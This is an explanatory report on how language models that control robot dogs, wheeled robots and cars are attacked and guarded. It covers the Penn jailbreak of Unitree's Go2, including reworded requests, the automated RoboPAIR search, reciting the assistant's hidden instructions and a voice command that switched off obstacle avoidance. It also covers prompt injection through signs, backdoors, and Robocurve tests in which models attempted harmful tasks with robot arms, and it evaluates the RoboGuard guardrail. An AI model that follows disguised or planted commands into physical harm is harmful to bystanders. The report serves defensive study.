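# Language models in control of vehicles and robot dogs: how they are attacked and how independent safety controllers can limit the harm

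## How language models steer vehicles and legged robots

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate new text. Over the past few years, engineers have connected these models to cars, wheeled robots and four-legged "robot dogs" so that people can instruct the machines in ordinary language. Google researchers released an early system of this kind, SayCan, in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, SayCan used a language model to split a chore such as cleaning up a spill into steps a robot could carry out, like getting a rag and going to the spill.

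Anyone who can mislead the model may then be able to move the machine. Filters that catch harmful text are of limited help, because whether a movement is harmful depends on where the robot is. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to move forward, which may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The damage a misled model can do depends on which systems, if any, process its output before it reaches the motors.

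### From a sentence to a leg movement

Most of the control chain predates language models. It begins with cameras, joint sensors and often LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The robot's software uses their readings to build a map and locate the robot on it, and a planner computes a route. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe robots of this kind as highly reliable in partly unstructured settings but without any understanding of meaning. Such a robot could drive to a coordinate but couldn't interpret the word "kitchen". Below the planner, obstacle avoidance compares the intended movement with the latest distance readings and slows, turns or stops the robot. Motor controllers convert the result into forces at the wheels or joints.

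A language-model planner takes over the top of this chain. It receives an instruction and a description of the surroundings and returns a sequence of commands from a fixed list, such as "walk" or "go to". This list is the robot's function interface, or API. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this interface the privilege boundary because it is where a model's output gains the authority to move something.

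*LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that measured the chain using a small language model attached to a Go2, a commercial robot dog made by Unitree. Suppose someone tells this dog to go to the door, and the way is clear.

The dog in the experiment took written instructions; a robot that takes spoken commands first turns the speech into text. The planner receives the text along with the robot's position and heading, the position and shape of every object in the room, and the last action. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system supplied the positions. A dog in an ordinary building would have to estimate them from its own sensors, with more error. The planner returns the remaining actions, each consisting of a skill (walking or pushing) and a target. For the door, one action is enough, which is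 to walk to a given point and face a given direction.

The next steps do not involve the language model. A small trained network, called the navigation policy, handles obstacle avoidance. It takes the target and seven LiDAR distances spread across the half-circle in front of the dog, and outputs a walking speed and a turning rate. A movement policy converts the speed into desired angles for the twelve leg joints, and a joint controller converts the angles into torques. Once the dog is within 15 centimetres and 15 degrees of its target and has almost stopped, the software queries the planner again.

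| Layer | Output | Updates per second | Distance covered between updates at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner | skill and target | about 1 | 1 m |
| Navigation policy | speed and turning rate | 10 | 10 cm |
| Movement policy | joint angles | 50 | 2 cm |
| Joint control | torques | 200 | 5 mm |

If a person steps out half a metre in front of the dog while it walks at one metre per second, the dog will reach them in half a second. The planner produces about one answer per second, so it cannot finish a reply in that time, but the navigation policy gives the dog about five chances to turn or stop. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in one second.

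The planner is less useful as a safety device than "about one answer per second" suggests, because the software does not query it along the way. If the navigation policy gets stuck or goes wrong, the planner issues no alternative command, and Jetti and colleagues counted such runs as failures. Larger models are slower. The small planner needed about half a second per action, while GPT-5.5, queried over the internet, needed about seven seconds.

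Bypassing the lower layers does not help either, because current language models are too slow to control a robot's legs directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave several language models direct control of robot joints. The researchers estimated that controlling the legs in real time would take roughly 83 commands per second, while current models manage 0.2 to 0.4. They had to pause the simulator between commands to get meaningful results.

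Models will get faster, and the gap of two orders of magnitude may close, but a faster model can still misperceive its surroundings. In tests by Berman and colleagues on a real Go2, one model identified a small trash can, concluded that it was safely off to the left, and walked the robot straight into it. Another model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and headed for the door until people stopped the robot. A controller below the language model therefore has to prevent collisions using fresh distance readings, regardless of what the model has concluded about the scene.

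Obstacle avoidance does not always run. In the October experiment, the navigation policy reads the LiDAR but the pushing policy does not, because the dog has to touch a box to push it. As a side effect of this sensible design, the language model planner controls whether obstacle avoidance runs when it chooses between "push" and "walk". In two of the hardware runs, the pushing policy drove the dog past the boundary of the room, although nobody was attacking the system.

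### Three ways of attaching a model

The planner for the dog described above calls functions. Its model returns a list of actions, while other planners write short programs that call the robot's functions. Both kinds of output can be read before anything moves, so a guardrail, which is a component outside the planner, can check the plans and block or replace unsafe ones. The function interface also limits what the planner can do, because calling a function the robot lacks has no effect.

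Some driving models write plans from video. NVIDIA's Dolphins, for example, takes a short clip of a road scene and a written request and responds with a driving plan. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested it on seven such clips in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. Other software would have to convert the written plan into a path before a vehicle could follow it, so the danger of a bad plan depends heavily on which plans that software accepts.

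A vision-language-action model leaves out the written plan, or at least does not depend on it. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* puts the contrast simply: a language model takes in text and gives out text, whereas this kind of model takes in text, images and information about the robot and gives out actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that modern versions share. A visual encoder turns camera images into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into movement commands. What the whole learns is a probability distribution

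π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l),

the probability of each possible action *a* at time *t*, given everything observed up to that time and the instruction *l*. It usually learns this by imitating recorded demonstrations. In a car the actions can form a driving path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which the news digest *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* describes as an open model of 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), belongs to this family and also displays its reasoning.

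Many of these models output several future actions from a single observation, which makes motion smoother but means the machine briefly acts on outdated information. The larger change for security is that there may be no function calls to inspect, so a checker has to judge the path or the motor commands. Li and colleagues argue that because the combined model contains a language model, it inherits that model's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to misleading text.

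In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the models wrote code while a separate controller kept the robot on its feet, and that all nine earned full marks for steering through a warehouse but none got any laundry into a washing machine. The warehouse result is the relevant one for vehicles and robot dogs. Steering through real corridors has been harder. In the July tests by Berman and colleagues, every model failed to take a real Go2 once around an office using only its camera. Models can also control a machine directly, but slowly. Understanding Robots describes a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra drove a car in a parking lot,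 but had to pause for seconds at a time between movements.

### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model do something its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. A chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the model produces the forbidden text, but Huang and colleagues stress that a robot's model must also produce commands the machine can execute. Many chatbot jailbreaks fail on robots because the model calls functions that do not exist.

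Language models sometimes attempt dangerous physical tasks without being jailbroken. In a September 2026 test covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, the company Robocurve plainly asked models to do dangerous things with robot arms, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Excluding one task that involved stabbing a doll, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials. Training a model to refuse harmful text evidently does not reliably make it refuse harmful movements.

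An attacker can use prompt injection without talking to the robot. The attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in a document or on a sign, and the model treats it as an instruction. Better vision would not prevent this, because the robot already reads the text correctly. Liu and colleagues point out that the camera may be working perfectly while the robot gives a sign authority that only the user should have. They distinguish this from attacks that corrupt the sensor reading itself, such as a printed pattern that makes the model misjudge the scene, because the remedies differ.

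A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular word or object. Attackers design the backdoor so that the model works normally without the trigger, so good results on ordinary tasks are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

Researchers usually summarise such attacks by an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. The figure means little unless readers know which step counted as success. Liu and colleagues list three steps: the model accepts the request, the planner produces a matching plan, and the robot carries it out. Many studies measure only the first, which overstates the physical risk. The Robocurve trials used plain requests, not attacks in the strict sense, but they give an idea of the gap between accepting a task and completing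 it. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of its 100 tasks and completed 60.

### The attacker's access and the model's powers

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the system. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights (the trained parameters that determine its behaviour). Grey-box access means partial knowledge, such as which model the robot uses and what its function interface looks like. Black-box access means the attacker can only send requests and watch what happens.

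Huang and colleagues regard white-box attacks as the most potent but least practical kind, typically carried out by an insider or made possible by a leak. That is true of closed products but not of models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and study. Several driving models have open weights.

The three labels also conflate how much of the model an attacker can reach with how much of the machine the model can reach. When Robey and colleagues introduced them for robots, they defined the grey-box case partly by what the model may do. In that case, the model can guide the robot through high-level commands but has no control over the lower-level controllers or output filters. That limit is part of the machine's design and would exist even without an attacker.

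The attacker's access mostly affects how easy an attack is to find and how reliably it works. The possible consequences of a successful attack depend on what the model can control. If a planner can only name destinations and cannot interfere with the obstacle-avoidance layer below it, an attack can send the robot to the wrong room. A planner that sets speeds can cause more harm, and one that can change the settings of a safety-relevant subsystem (a part whose failure or shutdown can lead to injury, such as braking or an emergency stop) can cause much more.

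A person's access to a model and the model's control over a machine vary independently. Someone who downloads a driving model to a desktop computer has full access to it, but the model controls no car. A user talking to a closed commercial robot dog has the least access, yet on one version of the Go2 the robot's model could switch off obstacle avoidance. The robot dog would seem safer than the downloaded model if we compared only their levels of access.

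Experiments suggest that how well a model controls a robot depends partly on the access it is given. Berman and colleagues gave one model, Claude Mythos Preview, a cursor it could use to identify the object at a point in the camera image and find its distance. The model's success rate with a simulated robot arm rose from 6 to 32 percent on a set of ten tasks, with no change to the model itself. Testing the model on its own would not have revealed this difference. Berman and colleagues conclude that evaluations should treat access level as a core part of the system.

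Liu and colleagues add a system-level category for attackers who can reach the robot's internal messages, network links or passwords, and can therefore send movement commands without manipulating any model. Guardrails that check the planner's output don't cover those commands. An independent safety controller, which limits or overrides commands and which the planner can't reconfigure or switch off, might still intercept them. It restrains a misled planner as long as its limits are right. Against an intruder with root access, meaning complete control of a computer's operating system, its effectiveness depends largely on whether it runs on that same computer.

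## The Unitree Go2: obstacle avoidance that the language model could switch off

In October 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published what they describe as the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use. The robot was Unitree's Go2, a robot dog on sale since July 2023, with a voice assistant called BenBen. The dog usually refused to carry out harmful actions when the researchers asked plainly, but they got it to do so by rewording their requests. They could also get it to turn off its obstacle avoidance.

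### The experiment

Robey and colleagues tested the Go2, the Dolphins driving model and a wheeled robot called the Jackal in the same way, choosing seven harmful actions for each. On the Go2 these were delivering a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, searching for weapons, knocking warehouse shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden zone, secretly watching people and walking into someone. The researchers tried each action five times with each type of request, which made 35 trials per type for each system, and two experts checked the results. A trial on the Go2 counted as a success only if the dog physically did what the request asked, which is a stricter test than whether a model writes a plan.

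| Type of request to the Go2 | Successes in 35 trials |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 |
| Same movements, without the harmful purpose | 34 |
| Plain request inside a fixed template | 31 |
| Fixed template with the robot's own function names | 35 |
| Automated search designed for chatbots | 13 or 17 |
| Automated search designed for robots (RoboPAIR) | 35 |

RoboPAIR has one language model reword a request for up to ten rounds while others check whether the answer is harmful and whether the robot could execute it. It succeeded in every trial on all three machines. On the Go2, the fixed disguises already worked almost every time, so RoboPAIR could improve on them only slightly. Robey and colleagues ask whether an automated search is necessary.

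The researchers did most of the work away from the robot, running the search on a computer with OpenAI's models and a copy of BenBen's hidden instructions, which they had got the assistant to recite. They then read the finished requests aloud into Unitree's phone app. Robey writes in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that voice was the only way to reach the assistant. Wojcik (2024) reports in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* that RoboPAIR needed "just days" to defeat all three systems.

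### The off-command

BenBen's hidden instructions list 24 functions, most of them movements such as walking, sitting down and jumping forward. To move the dog, the model wrote a function's name into a short piece of code, which the robot's software extracted from the model's answer and ran. One function turned obstacle avoidance on or off. The model called it in the same way as the others, and the instructions set no condition for its use.

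In the collision task, Robey and colleagues dictated a request that combined this function with an instruction to walk forward, so that the dog would collide with any obstacle in its path. They give no separate success rate for switching off obstacle avoidance, but requests containing function names worked in all five collision trials.

Obstacle avoidance is on by default, according to Unitree's 2023 manual for the Go2. The owner can turn it off by pressing a button on a handheld remote control once, and turn it back on by pressing the button twice. The manual also lists fixed voice commands such as "lie down" and "roll over". None of them turns off obstacle avoidance, although the manual refers owners to the app for more phrases. The language model may have been the first feature that let users turn off obstacle avoidance by voice.

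A light on the dog's head turns from green to blue when avoidance is switched off, but few bystanders will know what blue means. When the dog is following its owner, the light is purple even if avoidance is off.

Unitree tells owners to keep the dog at least two metres from obstacles and crowds. BenBen's functions included a running gait, and Unitree gives the dog's top speed in the laboratory as 5 metres per second. At that speed, the dog covers two metres in 0.4 seconds. BenBen may not have been able to run that fast, but a bystander two metres away would have little time to react even if the dog ran at a moderate speed.

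According to the manual, obstacle avoidance works only when the dog moves forward. The model could also make the dog walk backwards, so keeping obstacle avoidance on would have prevented some collisions but not all.

### A fault of permissions

Training the model better to refuse the off-command would be a weak protection, since small changes in wording turned refusals into compliance in the Penn results. A more basic problem is that the model could turn off obstacle avoidance for anyone, so nobody had to decide whether a particular speaker should be allowed to do it.

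Whoever holds the remote control can switch off obstacle avoidance, but with BenBen, anyone who could persuade the model could do so. The hidden instructions call every speaker the dog's "master", with no rule for telling an owner from a visitor, and give the correct execution of commands "absolute priority".

Computer security researchers call this a confused deputy: a program that has more powers than the person it is serving, and that the person can induce to misuse them. If *P*(speaker) is the set of things a speaker is allowed to do and *P*(model) is the set of things the model is allowed to do, a speaker who can persuade the model effectively has

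*P*(speaker) ∪ *P*(model),

the powers in either set. Better training makes persuasion harder but leaves *P*(model) as it was. A safer rule is to give the model only those powers that the designer would give to the least trusted person who can talk to it. A visitor may reasonably ask a robot dog to sit or wave. Few designers would hand the same visitor a switch for its obstacle avoidance.

The off-command is a concern mainly when someone other than the owner talks to the dog. Families, schools and police forces also use these dogs, and the person holding the phone may not be the person responsible for the robot. The researchers spoke through the phone app, which an owner pairs with the dog. If only the owner ever talks to the dog, the command gives nobody new control, because an owner can turn off obstacle avoidance anyway.

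The off-command could also have caused an accident without an attacker. BenBen's instructions warn the model that speech recognition may confuse words that sound alike. They also encourage it to perform actions on its own initiative to amuse the owner. A misheard sentence or a badly chosen trick could in principle have led the model to call the off-command, and there is no sign that anyone would have had to confirm it.

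Switches that turn off obstacle avoidance are common in interfaces for programmers. Lenovo's *High-Level Motion Service Interfaces* lists one alongside a software emergency stop, and the drone maker DJI confirms that developers can disable collision avoidance on two of its drones. A programmer may have good reason to use such a switch, for instance to fly close to a structure, and can test the program first. Unitree's mistake was to give the switch to a model that takes orders in conversation.

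### Designs that would have blocked the request

The simplest fix is to remove the command that turns off obstacle avoidance from both the model's instructions and the software that runs the model's code. If it were removed only from the instructions, a speaker who knows the function's name could still dictate it, much as the Penn researchers did. Owners would lose a small convenience, but they could still turn off obstacle avoidance with the remote.

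Some jobs require the dog to touch things, such as pushing boxes in the October 2026 experiment. For these jobs, the model could send a request to turn off obstacle avoidance, but a person would have to do it with a physical key or button. The button on the Go2's remote would be enough if it were the only way to turn obstacle avoidance off. People forget to turn protections back on, so the switch should also have a timer that does it for them.

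The obstacle-avoidance software itself could also reject the language model's off-command. It would accept changes to its settings only from the remote and treat everything from the model as a request to move. This protection would still work if a programmer later added the wrong function to the model's list.

It does depend on the software knowing where a command came from, which an intruder may be able to fake. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found wireless and firmware flaws in the Go2 that would let an attacker send commands without going through the model. They recommend isolating safety-critical motion control from the parts of the robot that users talk to.

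Robey considers it unclear how anyone could add a defence against jailbreaks to a closed product such as the Go2. That is a fair worry about jailbreaks in general, and about outsiders trying to protect a robot whose software they can't change. But the command that switches off obstacle avoidance is an easier problem, because Unitree could remove it without having to make the model better at recognising disguised requests.

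### When harm depends on the surroundings

Keeping obstacle avoidance on would have helped prevent at most two of the seven actions in the experiment, walking into someone and perhaps knocking over shelves. A robot dog can block an exit or photograph people without touching anything.

Most of these actions consist of movements that are harmless in themselves. In the bomb task, the dog walked forward one metre and sat down, which is dangerous only if it has a bomb on its back or someone is in the way.

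What the dog carries also matters. The company Throwflame sells a Go2 with a flamethrower mounted on it. Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that a YouTuber used a voice command to make this version shoot flames at him.

This complicates the most striking result, the 34 successes in 35 trials for requests that left out the harmful purpose. Obeying a request to walk forward and sit down is normally correct, because a robot dog that refused would be useless. In the experiment, however, the dog had just refused the same movements when the researchers stated the purpose. That exchange was still part of the conversation, so a careful person would have connected the two requests.

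In the Go2's case, Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that robots controlled by language models are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to trick them. The Go2's model refused 32 of 35 plain requests, so it usually recognised a harmful purpose when someone stated it, but it failed when it had to work out the purpose for itself.

A separate safety system can supply some of the missing context. LiDAR can detect a person ahead, even if it can't identify what it has detected. A map with forbidden areas can keep the dog away from emergency exits, as long as the dog can determine its position and the model can't edit the map. The dog's distance readings can't show that a package contains a bomb or that a photograph is for spying, so the owner has to control who may give the dog orders and what anyone may attach to it.

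Robey and colleagues call for filters that put hard physical limits on a robot's actions and take its surroundings into account. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) likewise calls for protections that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Both proposals are better suited to preventing collisions than to preventing surveillance.

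### Strength of the evidence

The results for single actions are rough because the samples are small. A type of request with a true success rate of 55 percent would still succeed in all five trials about one time in twenty. The totals are more reliable, since even a true rate of 92 percent would produce 35 successes in 35 trials only about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is generous because they cover only seven actions, all chosen by the researchers. But no plausible correction would close the gap between 3 successes for plain requests and 31 or more for the fixed disguises.

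*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot-dog security, cites the study as showing a 100 percent success rate in getting around the Go2's guardrails. The figure is correct, but RoboPAIR could try up to ten versions of a request on a computer before the researchers spoke one to the dog, so it doesn't mean that every disguised request will work.

BenBen also ran on an old model. The researchers inferred that it was GPT-3.5 from BenBen's own answers and the date when Unitree introduced the feature. Because they couldn't be sure, they repeated the search with GPT-4 as the practice target, and the resulting requests also worked on the dog in all 35 trials. This shows that an attacker doesn't need to know which model a robot uses. The trials don't establish how a Go2 with a newer model would respond, but the September 2026 tests with robot arms suggest that newer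 models are not obviously more careful with robots.

Robey and colleagues did not expect their results to lead to an imminent catastrophe, partly because they consider the need for physical access to the robot a significant barrier. Someone standing next to a robot dog with its owner's phone could do plenty of damage without a jailbreak. But this barrier comes from the way BenBen received its orders, and it disappears once a robot takes instructions from the internet.

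These doubts affect the success rates much more than the finding that a speaker could switch off obstacle avoidance. That finding requires only that the function was on the list and that it worked when the researchers used it.

### Unitree's response and the current assistant

Unitree does not seem to have responded publicly to the study. According to Choi, none of the three manufacturers replied to requests for comment. But Robey and colleagues sent all three a draft before publication, and they thank the companies' representatives, including Unitree's, for a "thoughtful dialogue". Wojcik, writing for Penn, says the university was working with the companies on testing their safety measures. It is unclear from these accounts whether Unitree removed the command that switches off obstacle avoidance.

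It is also unclear which model the assistant runs on today. Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, mentions "GPT" without giving a version.

In the most recent published test of the assistant, from December 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues found that it rejected inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unsafe role-play. They suspect that the two languages pass through different filters or even different models. Their examples involve speech, not movement, so they are weak evidence of what the dog would physically do. But they suggest that a year after the Penn study, the assistant's refusals depended heavily on how a person phrased a request.

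### Agent software in 2026

Researchers have since connected the Go2 to language-model agents, programs in which a model repeatedly calls tools to carry out a task. These systems give the model different permissions from BenBen's and let people give orders from much further away.

*AgentRob* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls a Go2 through an internet forum. A user writes a post that mentions the robot's name. A program checks the forum every 30 seconds, and a language model extracts the command from the post. A second model, which can also interpret camera images, then calls the robot's functions one at a time, checking each result, until it has completed the command. The program then posts a report as a reply.

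The second model can call four action functions (moving, greeting, making a heart gesture and doing a backflip) and two camera functions. This list is much shorter than BenBen's and has no command for turning off obstacle avoidance. The lack of that command protects people only if avoidance is already running, and the model can set the direction, distance and speed of the robot's movement. The backflip is also dangerous if a toddler is nearby.

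AgentRob is far less strict about who may give orders. The prototype's only filter is to ignore posts that don't mention the robot. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose further protections that they had not built, including a special forum role for robot operators, a filter for dangerous commands, limits on how often people can send commands, physical boundaries and a hardware emergency stop that overrides the software. In the terms used above, *P*(model) is small, but the least trusted speaker is anyone with permission to post.

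Stopping the robot is also a problem, because the four actions do not include a stop and the program finishes each command before it starts the next. A post asking the dog to stop would have to wait, possibly until the dog had done the damage. BenBen, by contrast, had a stop function.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried harder to limit the model in *OpenGo*, which connects a Go2 to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Users send instructions through the workplace chat service Feishu. The model may only choose skills from a library and set their parameters, such as distance or speed, within fixed limits. Before the model chooses, the software removes any skill whose conditions, such as suitable terrain or a valid posture, aren't met.

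The model cannot change a skill's code while the robot is operating. It helps write new skills, but each one has to pass a code review and a test in simulation before it enters the library. This arrangement is sensible because a jailbroken model couldn't invent a new movement on the spot or exceed a speed limit, though it could still pick the wrong skill.

OpenGo also records errors and users' comments, and uses them to adjust which skills it prefers and the default values of their parameters. Misleading feedback might therefore affect the dog's behaviour long after a conversation has ended, although the fixed limits would still apply.

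A separate safety tool on the robot triggers an emergency stop if the dog enters a dangerous state. How much this helps against a misled model depends on which states the tool recognises as dangerous and whether the model can influence the tool.

Li, Cao and colleagues tested how quickly the dog responded to instructions. They did not test attacks, so their restrictions plausibly help against them, but the benefit is unmeasured. The skill library so far holds only basic movements, and they plan to add obstacle avoidance as another skill. If avoidance runs only as part of that skill, the model could bypass it by choosing a different one, as the planner did for the box-pushing Go2. To prevent this, obstacle avoidance would have to run underneath every walking skill.

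## The Clearpath Jackal: a planner with limited powers, and a guardrail around it

Robey and colleagues, the Penn researchers who jailbroke the Go2, also tested the Jackal, a four-wheeled research robot made by Clearpath Robotics. They gave it a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had much less power over the machine than the Go2's language model had. The planner received typed instructions from users and a partial map of the surroundings, and replied with commands from a fixed list. It could not adjust the sensors, bypass the function interface or control the conventional software that did the mapping and driving. It also had no command like the one that switched off the Go2's obstacle avoidance.

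The researchers tested the same seven kinds of harmful request as on the Go2. Plain requests worked in 1 of 35 trials, while RoboPAIR, the automated search for rewordings, worked in all 35. Two simpler methods, a reworded follow-up after a refusal and a fixed template, worked in 32 and 30 trials respectively.

### Harm from permitted commands

The Jackal's planner can send the robot to a place on the map, have it explore an area or inspect an object, and answer the user or ask a question. In Robey and colleagues' published example of blocking an emergency exit, the whole plan is a single command to go to the exit.

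A robot without that command would be useless, and a ban on driving to exits would rule out harmless errands. One such errand in a later experiment was to check whether a door was closed and then return. Blocking an exit also begins with a drive to a door, but the robot then stays there. The function interface handles one command at a time, so it can't distinguish the two tasks.

A designer also cannot review every plan in advance. With two movement commands and twenty places or objects to apply them to, there are 40 possible steps and 40⁵, or about 100 million, possible five-step plans.

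The limits still helped. Every successful attack on the Go2 produced a physical action, but some on the Jackal had milder results. In the published bomb example, the robot only names the best place for a bomb. In the shelf example, it drives to a shelf, examines it and says it will knock the shelf over, although its planner has no command for pushing. The restricted interface also caused most requests from a search method designed for chatbots to fail. They led the planner to misuse its functions, and only 5 of 35 trials succeeded.

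The attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time on both robots, but a misled model could do more on the Go2. On the Jackal it could send the robot to the wrong place, while on the Go2 it could also disable a protection against collisions. Removing dangerous commands prevents the model from disabling that protection, but preventing it from sending the robot to the wrong place requires checking the whole plan against what is around the robot.

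### How RoboGuard writes its constraints

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks each plan before the robot carries it out. They tested it on a Jackal with a GPT-4o planner (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025).

Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's functions and a few rules in plain English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

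RoboGuard receives the robot's current map while the robot is working. The map is a graph, a set of points joined by links. Some points are places the robot can drive to, and others are objects, including people. A link between two places means the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a place means it can reach the object from there. The Jackal builds this graph as it drives, using LiDAR, a camera and software that recognises objects.

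A separate language model, which we call the constraint model, then applies the rules to the map. If the map shows a person on a stretch of sidewalk, the model turns the rule against harming people into a constraint never to go there. It works through the rules one at a time and writes a reason for each constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues call this model the "root of trust", a term from computer security for a component that the rest of a system relies on.

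The constraint model never receives the user's request, so rewording the request cannot change the constraints it sets. An attacker can still mislead the planner, but the resulting plan must then pass an ordinary program that checks it against the constraints without using a language model.

In one published example, RoboPAIR got the planner to look for a place to set off explosives. The map showed three people, two of them at the same spot. The planner chose that spot, and RoboGuard rejected the plan. The constraint model had already forbidden every place with a person in it. It had also forbidden inspecting the people, a knife, a hammer and a drill, and required the robot to leave the doorway if it went there.

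### Checking a plan with temporal logic

The constraints are formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Its basic statements, called atomic propositions, are here the commands the robot could carry out on the current map, such as "go to room 1". Operators combine them:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | always |
| F | now or at some later point |
| X | at the next step |
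| U | until |
| ! | not |
| → | if … then |
| ∧ | and |

Suppose a map has two rooms and the robot has one command, "go to". There are then two atomic propositions, goto(room 1) and goto(room 2). If room 2 is hazardous, the constraint model writes

G(!goto(room 2)),

which means "always, not go to room 2", or never go to room 2. With several rules, RoboGuard joins the constraints into one formula,

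φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾,

and a plan has to satisfy all of them.

Standard software turns this formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each step of a plan. The automaton for the two-room example needs two states, "no violation" and "violation". It starts in "no violation", which is an accepting state, and it can never leave "violation". Suppose the planner proposes going to room 1 and then to room 2.

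| Step | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| go to room 1 | no violation | no violation |
| go to room 2 | no violation | violation |

The automaton ends in a non-accepting state, so RoboGuard rejects the plan. If the plan had stopped after room 1, the robot would have carried it out unchanged.

The same notation can separate the blocked exit from the innocent errand. The constraint

G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit)))

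means that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must at some later point do something else. A plan consisting only of "go to the exit" fails, while "go to the exit, then go to room 1" passes. RoboGuard's instructions tell the constraint model to write constraints of this form for rules about blocking or obstructing a place.

When the automaton rejects a plan, RoboGuard returns the safety constraints instead. The published algorithm accepts or rejects each plan as a whole, so it doesn't remove one bad step from an otherwise useful plan. This is cruder than Ravichandran and colleagues suggest when they describe the result as following the user's preferences as far as safety allows.

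### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking stage always provides a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever plan *p* the language model proposed. This guarantee is strong protection against jailbreaks because it holds however an attacker words a request.

The theorem guarantees that plans comply with the constraints the constraint model has written, but not that these are the right constraints. If the model wrote none, every plan would pass and the theorem would still be true. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute RoboGuard's failures in their experiments to missing or inadequate constraints. Some scenes, for instance, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

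The published explosives example contains a smaller error. The map includes a place called construction_area_1, but the constraint against entering hazardous areas refers to construction_1, apparently by mistake. This did no damage, because a person was standing in that area and the rule against harming people had produced another constraint with the correct name. A simple program could catch such errors by rejecting any constraint that names something missing from the map.

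A less obvious gap is that the formulas restrict the robot's commands, not its position. The Jackal's "go to" command finds the shortest route through the map by itself, so a robot on its way to room 3 might drive through room 2 without ever receiving the command "go to room 2". The command for inspecting an object also drives the robot to wherever it can reach that object. As published, a constraint on "go to" therefore doesn't strictly keep the robot out of a place. It would be safer to check every place that each command takes the robot through.

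### Results in simulation and on the robot

For the simulated tests, Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of the seven harmful requests. They tried all 70 in small indoor, large indoor and outdoor settings, which made 210 trials for each type of attack. The maps came from real sites the robot had explored, with places and objects added or removed at random.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
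|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told whether RoboGuard blocked each plan | not tested | 2.5% |
| As above, and shown the map | not tested | 2.9% |
| As above, but shown the constraints instead of the map | not tested | 3.8% |
| Shown both the map and the constraints | not tested | 5.2% |

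The last four rows show a harder test, because the attacker could adapt to the guardrail and look for gaps in its constraints. Even with full access, the attacker succeeded in only about 11 of 210 attempts, compared with about 5 when it ignored RoboGuard. But RoboPAIR had five rounds to improve each request, half as many as in the earlier Jackal study, so an attacker with more rounds might have done better.

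The guardrail stopped more attacks when the constraint model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas. In a separate test on maps of an office building, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3 percent of trials against the full system. Without the reasoning step, it succeeded in 12.8 percent, and when the researchers also made the model's output more random, it succeeded in 25.7 percent. The theorem applies to all these versions, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of the constraints.

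The researchers then tested a real Jackal with five versions of each harmful request. RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With RoboGuard on, the robot still completed all ten safe tasks. In one trial, the robot was asked to find and hit a person, but the map did not yet contain anyone. RoboGuard let the robot explore, and once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, a new constraint stopped it from driving to them.

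Zero failures out of 35 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent. Ravichandran and colleagues think the real-world tests were easier than the simulated ones, because they could make the simulated scenes more difficult.

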